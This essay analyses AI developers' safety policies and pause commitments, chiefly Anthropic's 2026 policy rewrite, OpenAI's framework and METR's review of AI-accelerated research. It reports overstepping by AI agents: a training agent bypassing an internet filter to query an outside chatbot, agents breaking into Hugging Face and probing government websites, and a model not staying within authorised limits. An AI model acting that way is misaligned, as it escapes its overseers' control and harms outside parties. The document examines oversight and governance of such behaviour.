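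OpenAI's leaders published two principles for the whole industry a few hours after Amodei's essay. The first would cap how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise the cap as safety research advances. The leaders reason that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its goals were perfectly aligned with theirs. The second is the proposal for shared capability limits, which a developer could exceed only with adequate safeguards. According to InfoQ, the difference is that Anthropic wants the government to apply the brakes, while OpenAI wants to settle the standards first. OpenAI's principles will be promises like those Wang and colleagues scored until somebody outside the companies can enforce the standards.

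Amodei's route depends on Congress. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. They would need four more senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the Democrats would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin expects narrower measures to have a better chance. One would bar companies from training more powerful models until they fix the security gaps that could let China steal their model weights.

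## Clauses that loosen the promise when competitors move ahead

Until Congress passes a law that binds every developer, a less careful rival may overtake a company that stops to add safeguards. Anthropic cited this danger when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 and withdrew its general promise to pause.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, of which Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

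In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting model weights against theft by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the industry. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, because strong safeguards that would have stayed in place under the old rule may now never be adopted.

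Anthropic's old policy had an exception for competitors. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the American government to regulate them.

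Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's promises were therefore conditional in principle. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the 2024 exception read more like a measure for emergencies. He points out that it applied only when a rival had crossed the line or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross it first. He is right about the wording, which would not have let a company well ahead of its rivals use the exception.

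### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold. A model that could guide an amateur through making a weapon, but could not automate research, would not trigger them.

| Situation | What Anthropic has to establish | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
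| Anthropic leads | It has a highly capable model or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
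| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close competitor is careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | Nothing | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the others. It also describes the race that people worry about most.

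The first promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic does not define a significant lead. Suppose it is four months ahead and considers a lead of under two months insignificant. If it stops and its rivals gain a month on it every month, it may resume after two months, even if it has made no progress on safety. According to Mathur, Amodei said in November 2026 that the leading American developers were often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models were usually six to 12 months behind American ones. Any delay under this promise would therefore probably be short, if the promise applied at all.

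One careless competitor would cancel the second promise. If Anthropic had four close competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of being careful, all four would be careful only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic would also need to know about their unreleased models and internal safeguards. It concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

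The third promise is useful because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. If a rival invents a cheap filter that blocks twice as many dangerous requests, Anthropic should try to match it. But the promise does not cover a safeguard that would cost Anthropic more than it cost the rival, even if it would make the models much safer.

Anthropic added its statement about considering a pause in other situations only in April 2026, and described it mostly as a clarification. Version 3.0 had not forbidden such a pause, so the addition clarifies the company's intentions without creating a new obligation.

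### Similar clauses at other developers

OpenAI's exception is closer to Anthropic's old one. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

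These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, since OpenAI cannot act on a rumour about a rival or loosen its rules in secret. But the requirement to stay ahead of the rival is weak by itself. If OpenAI's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stops 40%, OpenAI could weaken its filter until it stops only 41% and still meet the requirement. The main protection is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

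Google DeepMind's clause is vaguer. In the February 2025 edition of its framework, the company warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not specify what would release it from its commitment or what it would then owe the public.

In its framework of the same month, Meta built the comparison into its thresholds, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, meaning that it offered something existing tools did not. A Meta model could therefore be classed as less dangerous because a rival had released an equally dangerous one. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids this problem.

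### Marginal risk

All these clauses rely to some extent on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to the risk other developers' systems already pose. The idea deserves more weight for some kinds of danger than for others.

Loosening a promise because a rival has moved ahead can be reasonable when the risk is misuse. If a criminal can already get advice on weapons from a rival's unfiltered model, a second unfiltered model of the same quality gives him almost nothing new. Accidents are different because a rival's carelessness doesn't make a developer's own system safer. Suppose two developers each have a 3% chance of losing control of their own system, independently of each other. The chance that at least one does so is 5.9% (1 − 0.97²), and if one developer stops, it falls to 3%.

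Even for misuse, the marginal-risk argument can lead every developer to leave out safeguards. If two developers both offer unfiltered models, each can correctly claim that adding a filter would achieve little while the other model remains unfiltered, yet filtering both would remove the danger. Each developer's marginal risk can therefore be close to zero even though together they create a large, avoidable risk.

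If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models would add little to that risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also discuss the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures make the reasoning easier to criticise, although a company could publish all of them and still be wrong about its competitors.

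### The case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in remarks quoted by thezvi that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

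A pause could raise the total risk of catastrophe by letting a less careful rival get ahead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 70% chance of reaching a very powerful model first, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does. A careless rival has the other 30%, with a 20% risk. The total risk is 9.5% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20%). A pause would cut the careful developer's risk to 3%, but if it also raised the rival's chance of arriving first to 70%, the total would rise to 14.9%. The pause reduces the total only if the rival's chance stays below about 38%. A short pause by a developer with a long lead could meet this condition, which is a reason for Anthropic to promise a delay when it leads.

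Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, thinks pausing alone would backfire politically too. He expects that in the current climate it would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. He also argues that a company with a good chance of winning a race can propose a slowdown more credibly than one that has dropped out.

Another argument is that staff have a strong reason to conclude that a threshold has not been met if declaring it met would force the company to pause. Karnofsky hoped that removing the automatic pause would make it easier to be candid in Risk Reports. This is plausible, but it works only if somebody outside the company reacts to a candid report, since Anthropic could otherwise admit a danger and carry on.

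Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites research by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, which found that a company could not currently protect its model weights against the most capable states and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it decided that this would defeat their purpose and openly dropped the promise instead.

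Karnofsky doubts more generally that anyone can specify in advance when it would be wise for a developer to pause alone, because that depends on the politics at the time and on who would find the evidence convincing. He does think such a pause could be right in some circumstances. He has described these in a private document, which may guide him but which competitors and the public cannot rely on.

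### The case against

Many people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports AI safety researchers, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. When a critic complained in an online discussion that the pause conditions were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were very clear and that the critic must not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

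Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement, on his own part as well as others'. His account is stronger evidence than critics' recollections because he was admitting a fault of his own and his employer's.

Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and supports dropping it, but thinks Anthropic should still answer for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz takes a similar view. Their objection therefore holds even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would have made the world less safe. The company gained trust, recruits and influence from a promise it could not keep, and people will reasonably trust its next promise less.

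A second objection is that competitive pressure is one of the main reasons to write a safety rule in advance, so a promise that yields to competition fails in the situation it was made for. A promise to delay only when no careless rival is near is like the chatbot team promising to run its safety check unless another company is about to launch. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, told Anthropic's staff that commitments exist so that others can rely on them when conditions are unfavourable.

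The objection is less damaging to a promise to match rivals' conduct, because such a promise can reward them for slowing down. But Appendix A works poorly as a threat or reward, because competitors don't know what Anthropic would count as a strong safety argument or what evidence would convince it that they had one.

Each developer also judges its own position. Two equally advanced companies may both believe they are behind, so neither thinks it has a lead it could give up for safety. Each may also believe that it is the more careful one and that the world would be worse off if the other won. In the worked example, the careful developer was right to continue because its risk really was 5% and its rival's was 20%. If both risks were 20%, there would be no argument for staying ahead.

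In remarks quoted by thezvi, Chris Painter of METR warned that losing a clear alarm could let danger rise gradually, with no single moment that made people stop. Risk Reports may record each increase, but a series of reports that each find slightly more risk than the last is easier to accept than a rule that halts training.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI but speaking only for themselves, viewed the change negatively at first and became more positive. They emphasise that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological misuse and theft of the weights. It also added the promise to match better safeguards elsewhere. The change weakened its commitments about more capable models.

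They still regard the loss of the pause promise as serious. Releasing a model in breach of that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting unacceptable risk would do the same. The loss troubled them less than it did others because they had never thought a pause likely. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting.

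The critics' most useful point is that Anthropic could have promised more on its own. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, for instance, or required board approval for any release above a certain capability. Neither would have given a rival the lead. Competition may justify dropping a commitment to an open-ended pause, but it does not explain why Anthropic replaced it with so little.

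### Conditions, amendments and abandonment

The dispute is partly about what kind of change this was. Suppose the accountancy practice tells its clients that two people check every letter drafted by the chatbot. It could change or limit that promise in several ways:

- **A condition stated at the start.** The practice tells clients from the beginning that only one person will check letters in the last week of January, when tax returns are due. Clients who dislike this can go elsewhere.
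- **An amendment by a stated procedure.** The practice writes to clients in June to tell them that from September only one person will check. They lose something they were counting on, but have time to respond.
- **Abandonment when the cost falls due.** On 30 January, with returns piling up, the manager drops the second check.

The manager could also rewrite the policy on the evening of 30 January, so that nobody formally breaks it. Even if she followed the amendment procedure, clients would lose the second check just when they needed it.

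Anthropic's old exception for competitors was a stated condition, but many readers missed it because it was in a footnote. The February rewrite was an amendment. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, its board approved the new text, and the company announced the change before it had to pause. Anthropic said the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones move ahead, had not yet arisen. Thomas says staff were discussing something like the new approach as early as January 2025, so the change was not improvised.

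In February 2026, the month Anthropic rewrote its policy, it was finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's work. If a model reached that threshold, the old policy would have required Anthropic to make what Williams and Freund describe as an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic could already see that it might soon have to meet this requirement. The rewrite removed both the threshold and the requirement, and it took effect on the day Anthropic published it, so outsiders had no time to object beforehand.

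The rewrite is therefore best described as an amendment made under pressure from a burden that was near but had not yet arrived. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly instead of silently breaking the promise later or changing it just before a release. Constantin reported that OpenAI made its own rewrite only after its Astra model had neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A change at that stage deserves more suspicion because the company already knows which model the new rule will affect.

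### Have the standards drifted?

Amendments that each look reasonable can add up to a much weaker policy, because readers compare each version only with the one before. A proposal for "retroactive if-then commitments" is meant to correct for this. Developers would act as though they had written their commitments several years ago, and adopt now the measures they would have promised then.

One of its examples is a rule someone might have written in 2020 to pause development if an AI appears to behave deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. Supporters of this idea believe models have already done so. The Associated Press also reported recent cases in which models appeared to evade human instructions. By this test, standards have fallen far. If a model meets Anthropic's sabotage threshold today, the company promises only to describe the risk and its monitoring.

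One problem with the test is that nobody signed the rule in 2020, so a person writing it now already knows what models have done and can choose a trigger that has been met. The test also treats every change of mind as a loss of nerve, although people have learned since 2020 that some worrying behaviour appears in models too weak to cause a catastrophe. Comparing the current policy with promises Anthropic actually made avoids the first problem.

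| Subject | Earlier rule | Later rule | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause (2023) | Delay only in certain competitive situations (February 2026) | Looser |
| Insiders who might steal model weights | Protection against all but the most sophisticated insiders working for a state (March 2025) | No requirement to protect against any sophisticated insider (May 2025) | Looser |
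| Automated research | Affirmative case required once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job (March 2025) | No threshold at that level (February 2026) | Looser |
| New biological and chemical weapons | AI significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond COVID-19 (February 2026) | AI replaces scarce specialists in developing weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse (May 2026) | Mixed |
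| Models used only inside the company | No regular public report on overall risk | Risk Reports cover those that pose significant extra risk (February 2026) | Stricter |
| Outside review | Not at the trust's request | The trust can request it (April 2026) | Stricter |

Anthropic adopted the change concerning insiders on 14 May 2025, the same month it brought the relevant security standard into force. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the dangers the standard was meant to address. That may be correct, but the timing still matters because the company narrowed the requirement just before having to meet it.

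The new wording on weapons is harder to classify as looser or stricter. A model that greatly helps a team of experts, but could not replace the rare specialist they lack, might have crossed the February threshold but not the May one. However, the May wording covers weapons that are less destructive. Anthropic said the revision better matched the danger it was worried about.

Anthropic has loosened its rules on when to stop and on some of the more expensive safeguards, and tightened its rules on disclosure and outside scrutiny. Some of the changes corrected mistakes, but mistakes alone would probably have led to corrections in both directions. The pattern fits Mowshowitz's prediction that the company will keep finding reasons to go ahead when stopping is expensive. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost to itself.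 The six-week training delay announced in November may or may not meet that standard.

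## What developers did when their triggers were met

Since May 2025, models from Anthropic and OpenAI have several times reached or come close to thresholds the companies had written down. The companies have also stopped work for reasons that appeared in none of their policies. To judge whether a pre-commitment changed what a developer did, readers need to know whether the developer wrote the trigger beforehand, who decided that events had met it, whether the company then did what it had promised, and what it lost by doing so.

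### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for models that could help people build biological weapons, and the company first applied them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, safety evaluators found that the model might be able to help novices build such weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that, based on Anthropic's modelling, a user might manage to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu. The safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), were mainly misuse filters and better protection of the model's weights.

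This case is the closest to Karnofsky's if-then commitment. Anthropic wrote the trigger in advance, could not rule out the danger, and had the safeguards in place when it released the model. It judged its own model, but it had little reason to avoid the finding because it had already prepared the filters and security controls needed in response. However, thezvi reports that Amodei later listed Anthropic's aggressive filtering of biology questions among the safety decisions that had hurt the company in some way.

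But Anthropic did not keep every promise it made in 2023. In its first policy, it committed to defining ASL-4, the next level up, by the time a model reached ASL-3, including tests to warn that a model was getting close to ASL-4. When Opus 4 came out, the policy contained capability thresholds for the higher level but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic decided to drop this promise on 31 March 2025 because capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels.

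The explanation is sensible, but Anthropic gave up the promise less than two months before releasing the model that would have required the company to keep it. The explanation also doesn't address one purpose of the promise, which was to make Anthropic define its next threshold before it had a model that might cross it.

A safeguard also has to keep working after launch. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic raised its earlier assessment of the weapons risk, though not above "low". Testing the models again would not have revealed the gap, because the fault was in the safeguard rather than the trigger.

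### OpenAI's stops in August and September 2026

OpenAI's framework called for halting development at the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not yet under the company's tightened controls. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

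Four days after that run resumed, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the model as the company's first at the Critical level. OpenAI then began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

Oddly, OpenAI restarted its largest run before it formally declared the threshold met. In its favour, the company paused on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof, which is how Karnofsky's buffer is supposed to work. But because the pause came before the declaration, OpenAI could choose its scope and length. The framework's halt would have covered all development, whereas the August pause covered only part of the training.

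The threshold may not have been the main reason for the pause either. In July, during a test of hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* links this incident to the growth in concern about AI safety over the following months. OpenAI would probably have tightened its controls after the breach even without a written threshold.

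No threshold triggered the September stops. OpenAI said that on 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

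The framework sets no stopping level for models that undermine safeguards, so OpenAI had not promised to give up the planned release, but it did. The decision reflects well on OpenAI's willingness to stop, but the framework had not identified the problem that mattered most that month. Outsiders had no written standard for judging whether OpenAI stopped soon enough or when it should start again.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

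Anthropic's declaration of November 2026 is easier to examine, because an outside organisation had just spent eleven weeks with the company's data. Anthropic had reached the opposite conclusion in its August 2026 risk report. It said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into production.

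Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", though rud.is found that it held this rating with noticeably less conviction than in February. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that its models scored too high for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, so the company had to rely more on its estimate of how fast research was moving.

METR, the testing nonprofit, had already criticised the argument in the February report. It published two versions of that review in May. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines described in the second version. A reviewer without a veto can therefore still influence what a company publishes, although improving a report's argument does not slow research.

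METR's next investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting two days before Anthropic published the August report. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the purpose was to examine the claim that Anthropic had not yet reached the threshold. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors.

#### What METR found

METR had records of training, computing power and headcount, as well as test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

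The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thought the pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or 3.

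Anthropic's own figure was 1.7, according to the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

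Including the unreleased models changes the conclusion about whether progress has sped up, as well as the estimated rate. Data from released models alone could support the argument that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had always doubted this argument but considered it valid until METR added the internal models. Nobody outside the company could have settled the question from public data.

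METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have helped to start it, but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research, though it considered this number very uncertain.

The report's least reliable figure comes from informal polls, in which staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If the twelvefold gain had been real and had carried over to the company, the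 index would have grown far faster than it did.

The 1.9 figure could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. But the figure may soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

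Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Scripps News reports some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team. thezvi praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all and suggests that Congress demand the full report.

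#### Had Anthropic reached the threshold?

The definition requires a pace double what Anthropic would expect now without AI's help, as well as double the old pace, so a pace of 1.9 times the old one is not necessarily a near miss.

METR's two central estimates give a rough answer for this second comparison. Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times its old pace, an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it contributes 0.72, and without it Anthropic would be working at about 1.18 times its old pace (1.9 − 0.72). The actual pace is therefore only about 1.6 times what it would be without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.18). To double the pace it would have without AI, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.4 times its old pace, which is inside METR's confidence interval but well above its best estimate.

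| If AI accounts for this share of the speed-up | Pace without AI (old pace = 1) | Actual pace compared with pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.36 | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 times |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.9 times |

On the published central estimates, Anthropic had not quite observed a doubling by either comparison. METR nevertheless thought the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, before the August report came out. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that from her reading of their report and the policy "it looks like" Anthropic had already crossed it. The central estimates don't rule this out, because the interval is wide and the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, but they do explain how the company and its reviewers could disagree about similar data.

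Zinner reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, based on a forecast, in a filing for its stock market listing. The declaration came five days after METR's report, but the report may not have been what persuaded the company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the same post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he promised that an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy would follow within weeks. At the least, METR's report would have made it awkward for Anthropic to repeat its August conclusion without explaining why the reviewers were wrong.

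A threshold that depends on expectations is only as reliable as the forecasts behind it, and the forecasts for 2026 had been poor. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In August, a company that relied on such forecasts could honestly have said that it did not expect a doubling soon, so being allowed to act on a forecast would not have made it act early.

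#### What the declaration required

Unless one of the competitor clauses applied, the declaration committed Anthropic to security projects, logging and checks on its models, but not to a halt. Under the policy, Anthropic is to use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It also promises to examine its models' internal workings and to test how well its checks on their behaviour withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

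Anthropic set no date for finishing this work and did not promise to hold back its research if the work was unfinished, though Rodriguez understands that Anthropic planned to finish it by the time it reached the threshold. That is a natural way to read a table that pairs thresholds with safeguards.

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in use inside the company poses significantly more risk from automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. This deadline matters for models like the three that METR examined, because a company could otherwise use its strongest system for months before the next regular report. However, as with the threshold, Anthropic itself decides whether the condition has been met.

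After the declaration, two of the competitor clauses could have required Anthropic to delay, one if it had a clear lead and the other if all its close rivals were careful. Both clauses also require a model that crosses the threshold or soon will, and Anthropic had just judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross it.

Neither condition was easy to establish that month. With Google so close, Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Google had released four frontier Gemini 4 models since mid-October, most recently Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Google says that Neon ranks first on one index of coding agents, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

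#### The steps of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and would keep each new model that advanced the frontier out of capability research for 14 days. Amodei called these measures "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them as first steps towards the legislation he was proposing.

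The policy permitted these three steps but didn't require any of them. Some of the security work announced the same day comes closer to being a promised response. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Both measures fit the policy's security goals, although the policy doesn't mention either.

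The steps also went beyond what Anthropic had told investors in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the company would admit embedded evaluators but would do the rest of its pacing only if the whole industry did. In the prospectus, Anthropic also made AI that helps to build its successors the core of its business plan, and warned that without such AI it would lose to its rivals. A month later, the company acted alone to slow that process slightly.

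This is to Anthropic's credit, but a decision that no rule required can also be reversed without breaking a rule.

Anthropic is to resume general releases once it is better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. Like the condition for starting pre-training, this gives a reason for stopping but doesn't specify what level of safety would be enough. Mathur describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that Anthropic could later extend. Amodei writes in his essay that he believes AI can be built safely, and promises in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, so the promise has no usable trigger.

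#### What the steps cost

Amodei wrote that the steps had led to "costly delays", and called the six weeks very substantial. METR estimates that progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it was, so six weeks of progress now equals more than 11 weeks at the old pace. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it if all its work stopped for six weeks.

Anthropic postponed only one stage of one model's development. Its researchers can keep improving their methods before the run begins, so the delay probably sets the company back by less than six weeks. The change in staffing may matter as much, because losing people for a year would slow capability research for longer than the postponement does. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment and monitoring, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including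 some senior technical leaders.

The 14-day wait slows research much less, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If a new model makes research 10% faster, researchers do 14 days' worth of work during the wait instead of 15.4, and can make up the difference in about 1.3 days once they have the new model. If a new model arrives every six weeks, the wait slows research by about 3%. Even if each model made research 50% faster, researchers would need less than five days to catch up.

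The 14-day wait does little to slow development, and Häggström's complaint that it is absurdly short is fair. The wait makes more sense as time for people to study a model before it influences the next one, which is also part of Amodei's reasoning. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious fault, but it would not have been enough to find the gap in the misuse filters that Anthropic overlooked for eleven months.

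Anthropic could afford all this, with about $131 billion on hand according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. But it had also just gone public. Scripps News reports that the company was valued at $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, and that the figure later settled at around $1.3 trillion. Google released Neon the day before the debut, though the dates alone do not show that either company was reacting to the other. Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the delay.

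#### How others read the steps

Amodei argues for acting alone because other companies copy good practices. He says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he claims, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a voluntary delay could influence rivals even though it does not bind them.

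He concedes that this works better for the leading company, but adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for the others. thezvi instead concludes from this that if a company can set an example from second place, it has less reason to stay in front, and that by racing for the lead it encourages everyone else to race too. He also thinks Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, so rivals who copied them would remain unsafe.

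The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. Google then released four frontier models in about five weeks. Companies can support a general slowdown without giving anything up until one of them has to go first, and a rival that agrees in principle may still prefer to wait.

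Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, attacked the essay from the other side, calling it "Skynet with a press office". According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei would give officials a kill switch over AI without explaining who would control the officials, and that rules written around the largest laboratories would let those laboratories shut others out. Both objections apply to the proposed law but not to the delay, which gives officials no power and places no burden on start-ups.

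People also disagree about how much weight to give a single costly decision. Nathan Calvin of Encode had listed reasons to doubt Anthropic's restraint, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on AI research that speeds up further AI research. Amodei replied with examples of restraint, including the delayed release of Mythos and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

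The November delay is open to the same doubt. A company that has just found 18,000 security issues has commercial reasons to protect its next model from theft, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk. The delay may have served both safety and Anthropic's business interests, which would make it a poor guide to what Anthropic will do when the two conflict.

In every case from May 2025 to November 2026, the developer itself decided when to act. The table sorts these decisions by what prompted them.

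| Set off by | What the developer did | Had it promised this response? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written threshold | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards (May 2025) | Yes, though it had narrowed or dropped related promises that spring | Strict filtering of biology questions |
| Written threshold | OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities (September 2026) | Partly; the framework also called for a halt to development | Few users for those abilities |
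| Written threshold | Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met (November 2026) | It had promised security work, monitoring and reports, but no general stop | Security and monitoring work |
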